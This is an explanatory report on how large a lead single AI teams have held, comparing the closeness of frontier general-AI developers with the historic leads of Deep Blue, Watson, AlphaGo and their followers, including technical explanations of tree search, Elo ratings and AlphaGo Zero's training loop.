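# Domains where a single AI team held a large lead, from AlphaGo to AlphaFold

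## What a lead is, and how close general AI developers are

General-purpose AI models can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build the strongest ones, chiefly OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Since 2024 these companies have overtaken one another every few months, and a group of Chinese developers has followed at some distance. General closeness is the claim that the best developers of general-purpose AI stay within months of each other in capability.

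In some narrower fields, by contrast, a single team has seemed far ahead. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, seemed to have no serious rival in the board game Go after its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best professionals in 2016. It also seemed to have no serious rival in predicting the shapes of proteins after its AlphaFold system far outscored every other entrant in a 2020 contest. Some writers take these cases as evidence that one developer could pull far ahead in general AI too. Others reply that narrow fields are easy to lead because few people compete in them. The argument is hard to settle because "lead" can mean several things.

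### Ahead of the trend and ahead of the rivals

A team's *lead over trend* is how far its new system beats the expected score, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose researchers hold a yearly contest scored from 0 to 100, and the winning score has risen by 2 points every year. The winner in 2010 scores 50, so the expected score for 2011 is 52. Instead, Team A's system scores 72. The extra 20 points equal ten years of progress at the old rate, so Team A's lead over trend is ten years.

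Team B, which has been working on a similar idea, scores 60 in the same contest. Team A's *lead over the nearest rival* is therefore 12 points. This lead is the difference in measured performance between the best system and the best one from another team on the same date. Team B scores 73 in 2012, so the *time to match* is one year. This is the time from a system's first public demonstration to the first system of similar strength from another team.

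Team A was ten years ahead of the trend and one year ahead of its rivals, and either figure could accurately be reported as its lead. Team B closed the 12-point gap in one year because the new idea sped up progress for every team that had it. Judging the gap by the old rate of progress would wrongly suggest six years of work.

Time to match depends on public dates, which can make a lead look shorter or longer than it was. A leader may hold a result for months before anyone outside hears of it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), reports that OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, records that OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Delays like these make the leader's true advantage longer than the release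 dates suggest. But if another team already has an equal system and publishes it a year later, or never publishes it because coming second attracts little attention, outsiders will record a long lead that did not exist.

A match is also weaker evidence of a rival's own ability if the rival used the leader's work. An *independent match* is one that a team reaches without the leader's code, trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or outputs, though the team may use the leader's published method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a developer with little computing power can try to keep up. Such a developer can find better methods itself, rebuild the leader's methods from public information, gossip and newly hired staff, or train on text that the leader's model has produced, which people in the field loosely call distillation. A match is still independent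 if the developer rebuilt the methods from public information, but not if it used distillation. Hiring an engineer who remembers how the leader's methods worked falls somewhere in between. Even an independent follower has the advantage of knowing that the result is possible, which the leader did not know.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, makes it harder to judge how close general AI developers are. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. The Epoch AI essay's guess is that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold but probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage. The newsletter Interconnects judged that it contributed at most a small part of the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Distillation may therefore explain some of the closeness between Chinese and American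 models, though nobody outside the companies knows how much.

### How close the general developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides the fullest record of who led and for how long. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of them, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

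By Epoch AI's dating, GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. That date comes from Claude 3 Opus's version name; Anthropic released the model on 4 March. Another 218 days passed between GPT-4's training and its release, so OpenAI had a model of that strength for some 19 months before a rival released a better one. The true gap was shorter, because Anthropic must also have had Claude 3 Opus for a while before releasing it. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, and Epoch AI puts the median time at the top, from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, at about seven weeks.

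The seven-week figure makes the race look closer than it was, for two reasons. Epoch AI counts any rise in score as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error. The figure also tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's own o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 days, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Three weeks later, o3 put OpenAI back in front. By Epoch AI's scores, o3 and its successors kept the company there for seven months, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro arrived on 18 November. Rivals were not far behind during that time. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, equalled o3's score in July 2025, less than three months after o3's release. When leads are counted by company, general AI developers still look close, but within half a year or so of each other rather than within weeks.

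The o1 models are also a real counterpart to Team A. They were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, the best score would have risen from 130 in June 2024 to about 131.4 in September. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, roughly ten months ahead of that trend, though the error range on its score means the figure could be anywhere from three to thirteen months. OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks in January 2025, 4.3 months later, according to a 2026 analysis, *How far behind are open models?*. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived.

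In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. At the rate above, that three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress. But Google had only just caught up. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 in early September, about the level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached in March.

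In November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested it alongside OpenAI's newest model as the two leaders of the index.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese developers trail by more, as do developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The two groups overlap heavily. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It put the average lag for open-weight models at four months in the first months of 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, was about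 as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures, based on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, which is one reason estimates differ.

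The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* finds across 17 benchmarks that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. This is most likely because developers of open models train towards public tests, on purpose or not. Part of the difference could also come from outside companies running the open models badly during private testing.

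In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

Analyses disagree on whether the followers are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras and find that open models match the first closed model of each new era in about half the time it took in the previous one. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1, and 4.8 months in the era of AI agents, which Cloutier and colleagues date from Claude Opus 4.5. *How far behind are open models?* finds instead that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Both results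 could be true, because matching the model that opened an era is easier than keeping pace with everything the leaders release afterwards. Keeping pace is the relevant test of how close developers are in general, and on that test the followers have lost ground since January 2025.

### What a general index leaves out

These figures all describe models that outsiders can test. A company may have a much stronger model in-house, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An index of released models therefore shows that no large public lead has lasted long, but it cannot rule out a large hidden one.

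A model with higher benchmark scores is not always more useful either. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the gap between open and closed models, because there is some evidence that open-weight developers optimise harder for benchmarks.

A single number also averages away leads in particular fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, it had set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences between general models are small. The problem is worse for highly specialised models, which may score low on the index however capable they are in their own domain. AlphaGo, for example, could not have taken most of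 the tests. Developers can have similar scores on a general index while one of them is years ahead in a field the index barely covers, so each narrow field needs its own measure.

### Neural networks, tree search, self-play and Elo

Several of the most famous leads arose in games, where a few techniques recur. One is the *neural network*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Its input, such as a board position, is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule to the sums and passes them to the next layer. Training usually begins with random weights and changes them in small steps to bring the network's output on known examples closer to the right answer.

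*Tree search* is choosing a move by exploring possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. The program considers each of its legal moves, then each reply, then each answer to the reply. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side give some 1.5 million lines of play. Go offers about 250 moves, which gives nearly four billion lines at the same depth. A program must therefore ignore most moves and judge positions long before the game is over. Programmers can write rules for both tasks by hand or train a neural network to do them.

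*Self-play* means training a program on games it plays against itself. The results show which moves and positions tended to win, and the opponent improves as fast as the program does. To copy the approach, a rival needs the rules of the game and enough computing power, but no private collection of expert games.

*Elo*, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess, is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score against each other. A win counts 1 and a draw one half. For players A and B with ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A is

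1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

If A has 2200 points and B has 2000, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and A's expected score is 1 / 1.316, or 0.76, so A should score about 76 points over 100 games. A gap of 400 raises the expected score to 0.91, and beyond that a few hundred extra rating points change the result of a match very little. The ratings also depend on who played whom. A team that tests a new program only against its own older versions can report a very large gain in Elo without learning how the program would do against other teams' programs.

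## Deep Blue and Watson, 1985 to 2011

IBM built two AI systems, Deep Blue and Watson, before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the dominant approach in the field. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Both wins made IBM's lead look large at the time, but the lead is hard to measure because neither system played much against other machines.

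### From a student project to Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu began designing chess hardware in 1985 as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Bell Laboratories had already built Belle, a special-purpose machine that was the first computer to play at the level of a national master, and a separate team at Carnegie Mellon had a machine called HiTech. Hsu's circuit for listing legal moves used the same basic algorithm as Belle's but fit on a single chip. According to *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999), machines built around this design ranked among the world's top chess programs for about the next ten years.

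The first of them, ChipTest, won the North American computer championship in 1987. Its successor, Deep Thought, played at the level of a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, earning a rating above 2650 on the US scale over 25 games. Kasparov beat it 2–0 in 1989. That year Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell joined IBM to build a machine that could beat the champion.

Their lead over other programs was not secure. In 1995 a prototype of Deep Blue lost to Fritz, a commercial program, at the computer world championship. In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, and the two were level after four games. Kasparov then exploited the machine's weaknesses to win the last two games and the match, 4–2. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the rematch, the team put more chess knowledge on the chip and made that knowledge adjustable between games. Deep Blue won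 3½–2½ in May 1997.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue used tree search and a scoring formula its designers had tuned by hand. The formula scored the positions at the end of each line of play, and the search worked backwards from those scores. Each earlier position took the value of the best continuation for the machine if it was the machine's turn, or the worst if it was Kasparov's.

The 1997 machine had 30 ordinary IBM processors and 480 chess chips. A typical search looked 12 plies ahead, a ply being one move by one player. One processor explored the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors shared these and explored four more plies, which produced about a million. The chips searched the last four plies, then followed any exchange of captures to its end, because a score taken mid-exchange would be misleading. The processors could also follow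 forcing lines, such as a series of checks, to about 40 plies.

Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole system sustained about 200 million, which gave some 40 billion positions per move. The machine saved a great deal of work through a standard technique called alpha-beta pruning. Once the search has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the remaining replies. If the program examines the best moves first, pruning roughly doubles the depth it can reach with the same number of positions.

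To score a position, a chip first made a quick estimate from the pieces left on the board and where they stood. It calculated a slower, fuller score only if the estimate was inconclusive, which happened in about 15 percent of positions. The full score added up features such as pawn structure, pinned pieces and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. Before the king had castled (moved to shelter beside a rook), the chip scored its safety on each side of the board and in the centre, then combined the three scores according to how easily the king could reach each place. Hsu's team, with help from grandmasters, chose the features and set the weights, rather than having Deep Blue learn them through self-play. The team changed some of them between games during the 1997 match.

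### How far ahead Deep Blue was

The full 1997 machine played only six games, all against Kasparov. The result implies a rating of about 2875, but Hsu warned against taking that figure seriously because six games are so few.

Hsu's team also privately tested its chips against two of the best commercial PC programs. The team won all of the first ten games with a single chip, which a hardware fault had slowed to about the same search speed as the PC programs. Over 40 games, some with several chips, the team scored 95 percent. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 510 points, though Hsu gives a range of 300 to 500 depending on the formula. The first ten games suggest that much of this lead came from the chip's fuller scoring of each position, since the chip had no speed advantage in those games.

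But Hsu did not think the figure measured real playing strength. The IBM machines won by repeatedly exploiting the same serious weaknesses in how the commercial programs judged positions. The commercial programs' makers might have closed much of the gap by fixing a few faults. Hsu considered games against the grandmasters on the project more informative. Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on one workstation, outscored them by more than three to one, which put its rating above 2700, among the ten best players in the world.

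IBM then refused Kasparov a rematch and dismantled the machine. By August 2001, when Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) described the system, only Campbell was still at IBM.

### Ordinary programs catch up

Commercial programs kept improving, and between 2002 and 2006 several of them played Kasparov or Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000.

| Date | Human player | Program | Score (human–program) |
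|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| October 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| November–December 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

The later programs, which ran on computers that anyone could buy, took about five and a half years to match Deep Blue if the 2002 draw counts, or about nine and a half if only a win does. The earlier date is at least as reasonable, because a one-point win over six games is barely stronger evidence than a draw over eight. Kramnik also had better conditions in 2002 than Kasparov had in 1997. He practised against a copy of Deep Fritz for months, whereas IBM would not show Kasparov any of Deep Blue's recent games. Commercial programs may have caught up even sooner. Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against grandmasters at Dortmund in 2000,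 a result worth a rating of 2703, which is close to Hsu's estimate for Deep Blue Jr.

The 2006 score, recorded in FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006), slightly overstates how well Deep Fritz played, because Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move from an even position in the second game. The program's win in the last game was more convincing. ChessBase, which publishes Fritz, reported that grandmaster commentators thought Kramnik had a substantial advantage in that game while Deep Fritz scored the position in its own favour.

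ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* gives the program's speed during the match as about 9.5 million positions a second, a twentieth of Deep Blue's. Yet it typically searched 17 or 18 plies ahead, because it dropped unpromising lines much earlier than Deep Blue did. In 2009 a version of Fritz on a mobile phone won a tournament at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Programmers had replaced most of Deep Blue's computing power with better software. Hydra, a chess machine with 64 processors, still used special hardware when it beat the world's seventh-ranked player 5½–½ in 2005.

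*Historic trends in chess AI*, a study by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the ratings of chess programs. It used the best rating each year from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, no program was ten or more years ahead of the earlier trend. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress. Part of that jump came from hardware, because the association moved some programs to faster computers just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, arrived.

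This steady rise fits the match results, in which commercial programs reached the champion's level without any sudden breakthrough and well before neural networks transformed computer chess. But the study does not show how far ahead of the trend Deep Blue was. Deep Blue's custom chips would have excluded it from a list based on standard hardware. The complete machine never played another program, and by the time commercial programs were strong enough for an interesting match, it no longer existed. Its estimated rating of 2875 comes from games against one human, while the Swedish ratings come from thousands of games between programs, so the two cannot be compared directly.

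### How Watson answered a question

Around 2007, IBM Research was looking for a challenge that could attract as much interest as Deep Blue and was also relevant to its business (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010, *Building Watson*). It chose *Jeopardy!*. Slides of the same title by the project's leader, Ferrucci (2010), list "The Next Deep Blue" among the challenge's attractions.

On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. A correct answer wins the clue's dollar value, and a wrong one loses it. Before buzzing, a contestant needs to know how likely an answer is to be right. Ferrucci and colleagues studied nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 percent of the clues on average and got 92 percent of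 those right.

Watson first analysed the clue, for example by finding a word such as "country" or "maneuver" that indicated the type of answer. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literature, without using the internet, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. For about 85 percent of clues, the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick test cut the list to about 100.

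Watson then ran a new search for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. More than 50 scoring programs rated the passages it found. Suppose the clue asks who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and Watson finds a sentence stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts matching words rates the two men about equally, but one that analyses the grammar rates Nixon higher because Ford pardoned him. Other scorers checked dates and places, and could reject a candidate born after the time in the clue.

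Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer and combined all the scores into one estimate of confidence. The team had trained this last step on old questions with known answers, so Watson learned how much weight to give each kind of evidence. It buzzed if its confidence was high enough for the state of the game. A single processor needed two hours to answer one question, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 cores, which cut the time to three to five seconds.

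### Watson's lead over other systems

IBM staged the match at its laboratory on 14 January 2011, after almost four years of work, according to Ferrucci (2013). It aired a month later. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter, another champion, with $21,600, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’* (2011). The winnings exaggerate the difference in knowledge, since they also depend on bets and on speed at the buzzer. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that a few games could not meaningfully measure how well Watson answered questions.

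In IBM's own tests in 2008, an early version of Watson answered more than 50 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. Two older systems, IBM's PIQUANT and Carnegie Mellon's OpenEphyra, answered less than 15 percent correctly. The comparison favored Watson, because IBM had spent only four weeks adapting PIQUANT to the quiz and had put even less effort into OpenEphyra.

The older systems' developers had aimed at TREC, a series of evaluations with simpler questions than *Jeopardy!*. Both of those systems scored below 50 percent on TREC questions. Watson's software scored about 35 percent without adaptation, so it had no clear lead. It passed 60 percent only after IBM retrained it on TREC questions and added parts from the two older systems. PIQUANT had ranked among the top three to five systems at TREC, so there may have been a stronger rival that IBM did not test. Watson's lead was large at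 *Jeopardy!*, which only IBM had spent years working on, and much smaller on a test that others had prepared for.

Researchers at the universities of Maryland and Colorado came closest to attempting something similar. They built QANTA, a system that plays quiz bowl, a student contest in which players can interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. QANTA beat Jennings in an exhibition match in 2015, but quiz bowl's rules differ from those of Jeopardy!, so the result is only roughly comparable to Watson's win.

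General language models had probably overtaken Watson at answering questions by the early 2020s, though their developers had not set out to win quizzes. The exact date is unknown because researchers did not run the 2011 system on the tests they used later. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could answer most questions in a standard trivia test without looking anything up.

### Watson in medicine

IBM hoped to sell Watson's technology to hospitals and call centres. The TREC experiment gave some reason for optimism, since adding the new parts had taken only a few weeks. But the new task still consisted of short factual questions with known answers, and IBM had plenty of these to train on.

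Watson's lead at *Jeopardy!* did not give IBM a lasting lead in medicine, which was much harder. MD Anderson, a large cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on a Watson-based system to advise cancer doctors and shelved it before it entered clinical use. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business to an investment firm. Watson probably failed in medicine in part because a doctor choosing a treatment must weigh a patient's whole history, and the best choice is often not written down anywhere for a system to find.

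### Public contests with few rivals

IBM wanted a public event from both projects, and the Los Angeles Times called Watson's win a publicity coup for the company. Beating a famous champion gave each project a natural end point, since further improvement would have brought IBM much less attention. IBM dismantled Deep Blue, and it moved Watson from quizzes to commercial sales of the technology.

Few other organisations had a reason to spend as much. Makers of commercial chess programs needed products that ran on their customers' computers, so they would have had little use for a machine with 480 special chips. Some of the most likely competitors also worked with IBM. IBM had hired Hsu and Campbell from the chess project at Carnegie Mellon, and the university later helped build Watson.

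Deep Blue and Watson had few rivals, so the years before anyone matched them may reflect a lack of interest as much as the difficulty of the task. Because IBM stopped improving them, neither case shows how long a leader that kept improving would have stayed ahead.

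## Go: AlphaGo and its followers, 2015 to 2019

Go is a better test of how quickly rivals can match a leader than chess or *Jeopardy!*, because several teams were trying to match DeepMind's program, AlphaGo. DeepMind also kept improving AlphaGo for about two years after it first beat a professional.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateurs rise through the kyu grades and then the dan grades, while professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each amateur rank of difference.

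### Go programs before AlphaGo

Deep Blue scored a position by adding up its features. This method works badly in Go, where all stones are alike and the value of each depends on stones far across the board. From about 2006, programmers used random playouts instead. The program finishes the game many times from the same position, choosing moves more or less at random, and counts how often each side wins. Monte Carlo tree search combines these playouts with a tree of possible moves and runs more playouts for the moves that have done well so far.

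This made the best programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, about as good as strong amateurs. Zen reached 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server, in 2011. In March 2016 it beat the veteran professional Kobayashi Koichi, but still with a three-stone handicap in its favor.

By 2015 several groups, including DeepMind, had trained neural networks to predict the moves of expert players. At Facebook, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu began work on DarkForest, a Go program, in May 2015. Their paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), reports that DarkForest reached 5 dan on the KGS server after they added tree search, which put it level with the programs Zen and Crazy Stone. It came second in the UEC Cup, the main annual tournament for Go programs, in March 2016. But Facebook put little effort into the project. Fortune (2016) reported that the company had only one researcher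 working on it, whereas DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used one network to propose moves, another to score positions, and a tree search that combined them, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*.

The *policy network* takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games on KGS, adjusting its weights to make the human player's move more probable. The trained network's first choice matched the human's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier network. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, the training took four weeks on 50 GPUs, the graphics chips most researchers use to train neural networks.

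DeepMind then improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program at the time.

The *value network* takes a position and predicts who will win. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but positions from the same game are nearly identical and have the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind solved this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and training the value network on one position from each.

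During a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. Each simulation moved down the tree, choosing at every position *s* the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the bonus u steers the search towards moves with a high P. The bonus shrinks as N grows, so the search gradually relies more on Q.

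When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it with the value network and also by playing the game out to the end with a much smaller, faster policy. It averaged the two scores and used the result to update Q for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo still beat all other programs when it used only the value network's score, but the version that used both scores won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one. The search also worked better with the original policy network than with the improved copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the copy to find a single best one.

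### AlphaGo's results against programs and people

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When its opponent started with four extra stones, it still won 77 percent of games against Crazy Stone and 86 percent against Zen. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 Elo points, so a four-stone handicap should make up for about 900 points. AlphaGo's lead over its nearest rival was therefore probably at least that large. Some of this lead came from hardware. A summary of the paper on a Go forum, *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*, lists 48 CPUs and eight GPUs for AlphaGo, 32 CPUs for Crazy Stone and eight for Zen.

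DeepMind then tested successive versions against professionals.

| Date | Opponent | Version | Result for AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 |
| December 2016–January 2017 | Leading professionals, online | AlphaGo Master | 60–0 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | AlphaGo Master | 3–0 |

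Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, well below the world's best. DeepMind kept its match with him secret until it published its method on 27 January 2016, so rivals had less than two months to respond before the match with Lee Sedol.

Ke Jie lost the first game by half a point. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, called this "the closest margin possible" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*. The score is weak evidence that the game was close, because DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win regardless of the margin. After the match, DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition.

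### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. The program learned without human games, starting from random weights and the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that does both jobs from the earlier AlphaGo. Given a position, it outputs move probabilities, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. Zero's search used this network for every evaluation and had no playouts.

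The training relies on the fact that search improves on the network's first impression. Because the search looks ahead, the moves it tries most often are usually better than the moves the network would have chosen alone. The training loop has four steps:

1. The current network plays games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For every position, the program records the search probabilities, π, which are based on how often the search tried each move. At the end of the game it adds the result, z, which is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
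3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 percent of them, it takes over the self-play.

A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. In the third step, training reduces this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

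The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.

The second term, short for −Σ π(a) log p(a) over all moves *a*, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. Suppose there are three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search tries them 400, 1,120 and 80 times, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The term is then about 1.10. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's, so training raises the probability of the second move.

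The third term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ, multiplied by a small constant, c, which DeepMind set to 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, on 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. In DeepMind's internal tournament it had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan.

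The design of the network also mattered a great deal, though the absence of human games from its training attracted most attention. DeepMind trained networks of different designs on the same set of games and found that a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

### Fine Art and DeepZenGo

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, reacted within a day of the first AlphaGo announcement. According to the engineer Liu Yongsheng, a vice-president asked on 28 January 2016 whether Liu could build a Go program (Synced, 2017). The first version, demonstrated in March, played like an average amateur. By the end of June the program, later named Fine Art, played above 6 dan amateur level, and in November it beat a world champion online.

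By 9 March 2017, Fine Art had won 406 of its 534 online games, or 76 percent. Liu's team of 13 said that from mid-February it was winning about 90 percent of its games against national and world champions. On 19 March it won the UEC Cup, beating Japan's DeepZenGo in the final. The American Go E-Journal described both finalists as top professional level.

Liu said that Fine Art more or less followed the architecture in DeepMind's 2016 paper, with some improvements to the value network, and used fewer machines than DeepMind had reported. It learned from human games and self-play, and professionals helped find its faults. Because Tencent worked from the published method, if it matched DeepMind's results, it did so independently.

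Fine Art was still weaker than AlphaGo at that time. AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record makes a true win rate below 95 percent unlikely. By the Elo formula, a 95 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 510 points over the opponents, and a 90 percent rate to about 380. Master was therefore probably at least 130 points stronger than Fine Art, and possibly far more, assuming that the two faced similar opposition.

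DeepZenGo, a version of Zen with neural networks, had more mixed results against people. It lost 2–1 to the veteran Cho Chikun in November 2016 and, according to *World Go Championship 2017*, lost to two of the three top professionals it met in March 2017. But it kept improving. In September, *DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition* (Okun, 2017) reported that the program had won a competition in China, although Fine Art had been a favourite. Okun added that Facebook was not actively working on its own program by then.

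In January 2018 Tencent upgraded Fine Art, which then gave professionals a two-stone handicap and won 30 of 34 games. It beat Ke Jie, among others, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*. The upgrade came 12 weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper, but it is unclear how much Tencent took from the paper.

### Programs that followed AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's method needed no expert games and had fewer parts, which made it easier to copy. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) argues that attempts to replicate the first AlphaGo failed because outsiders could not easily get enough master-level games. This may be true of volunteers, but Fine Art shows that a large company could do it.

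Computing power was the greater obstacle after October 2017. Tian calculated in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that one GPU would need 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run. Leela Zero, an open-source project led by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, spread this work across volunteers' computers. By April 2018 it was the strongest Go program available for public download.

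Golaxy, a Chinese program funded by a Beijing investment firm, appeared the same month. It won 28 of 30 games against top players and then beat Ke Jie on 27 April, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018). Golaxy's chairman said the program could reach AlphaGo's level from fewer games, but no match tested that claim.

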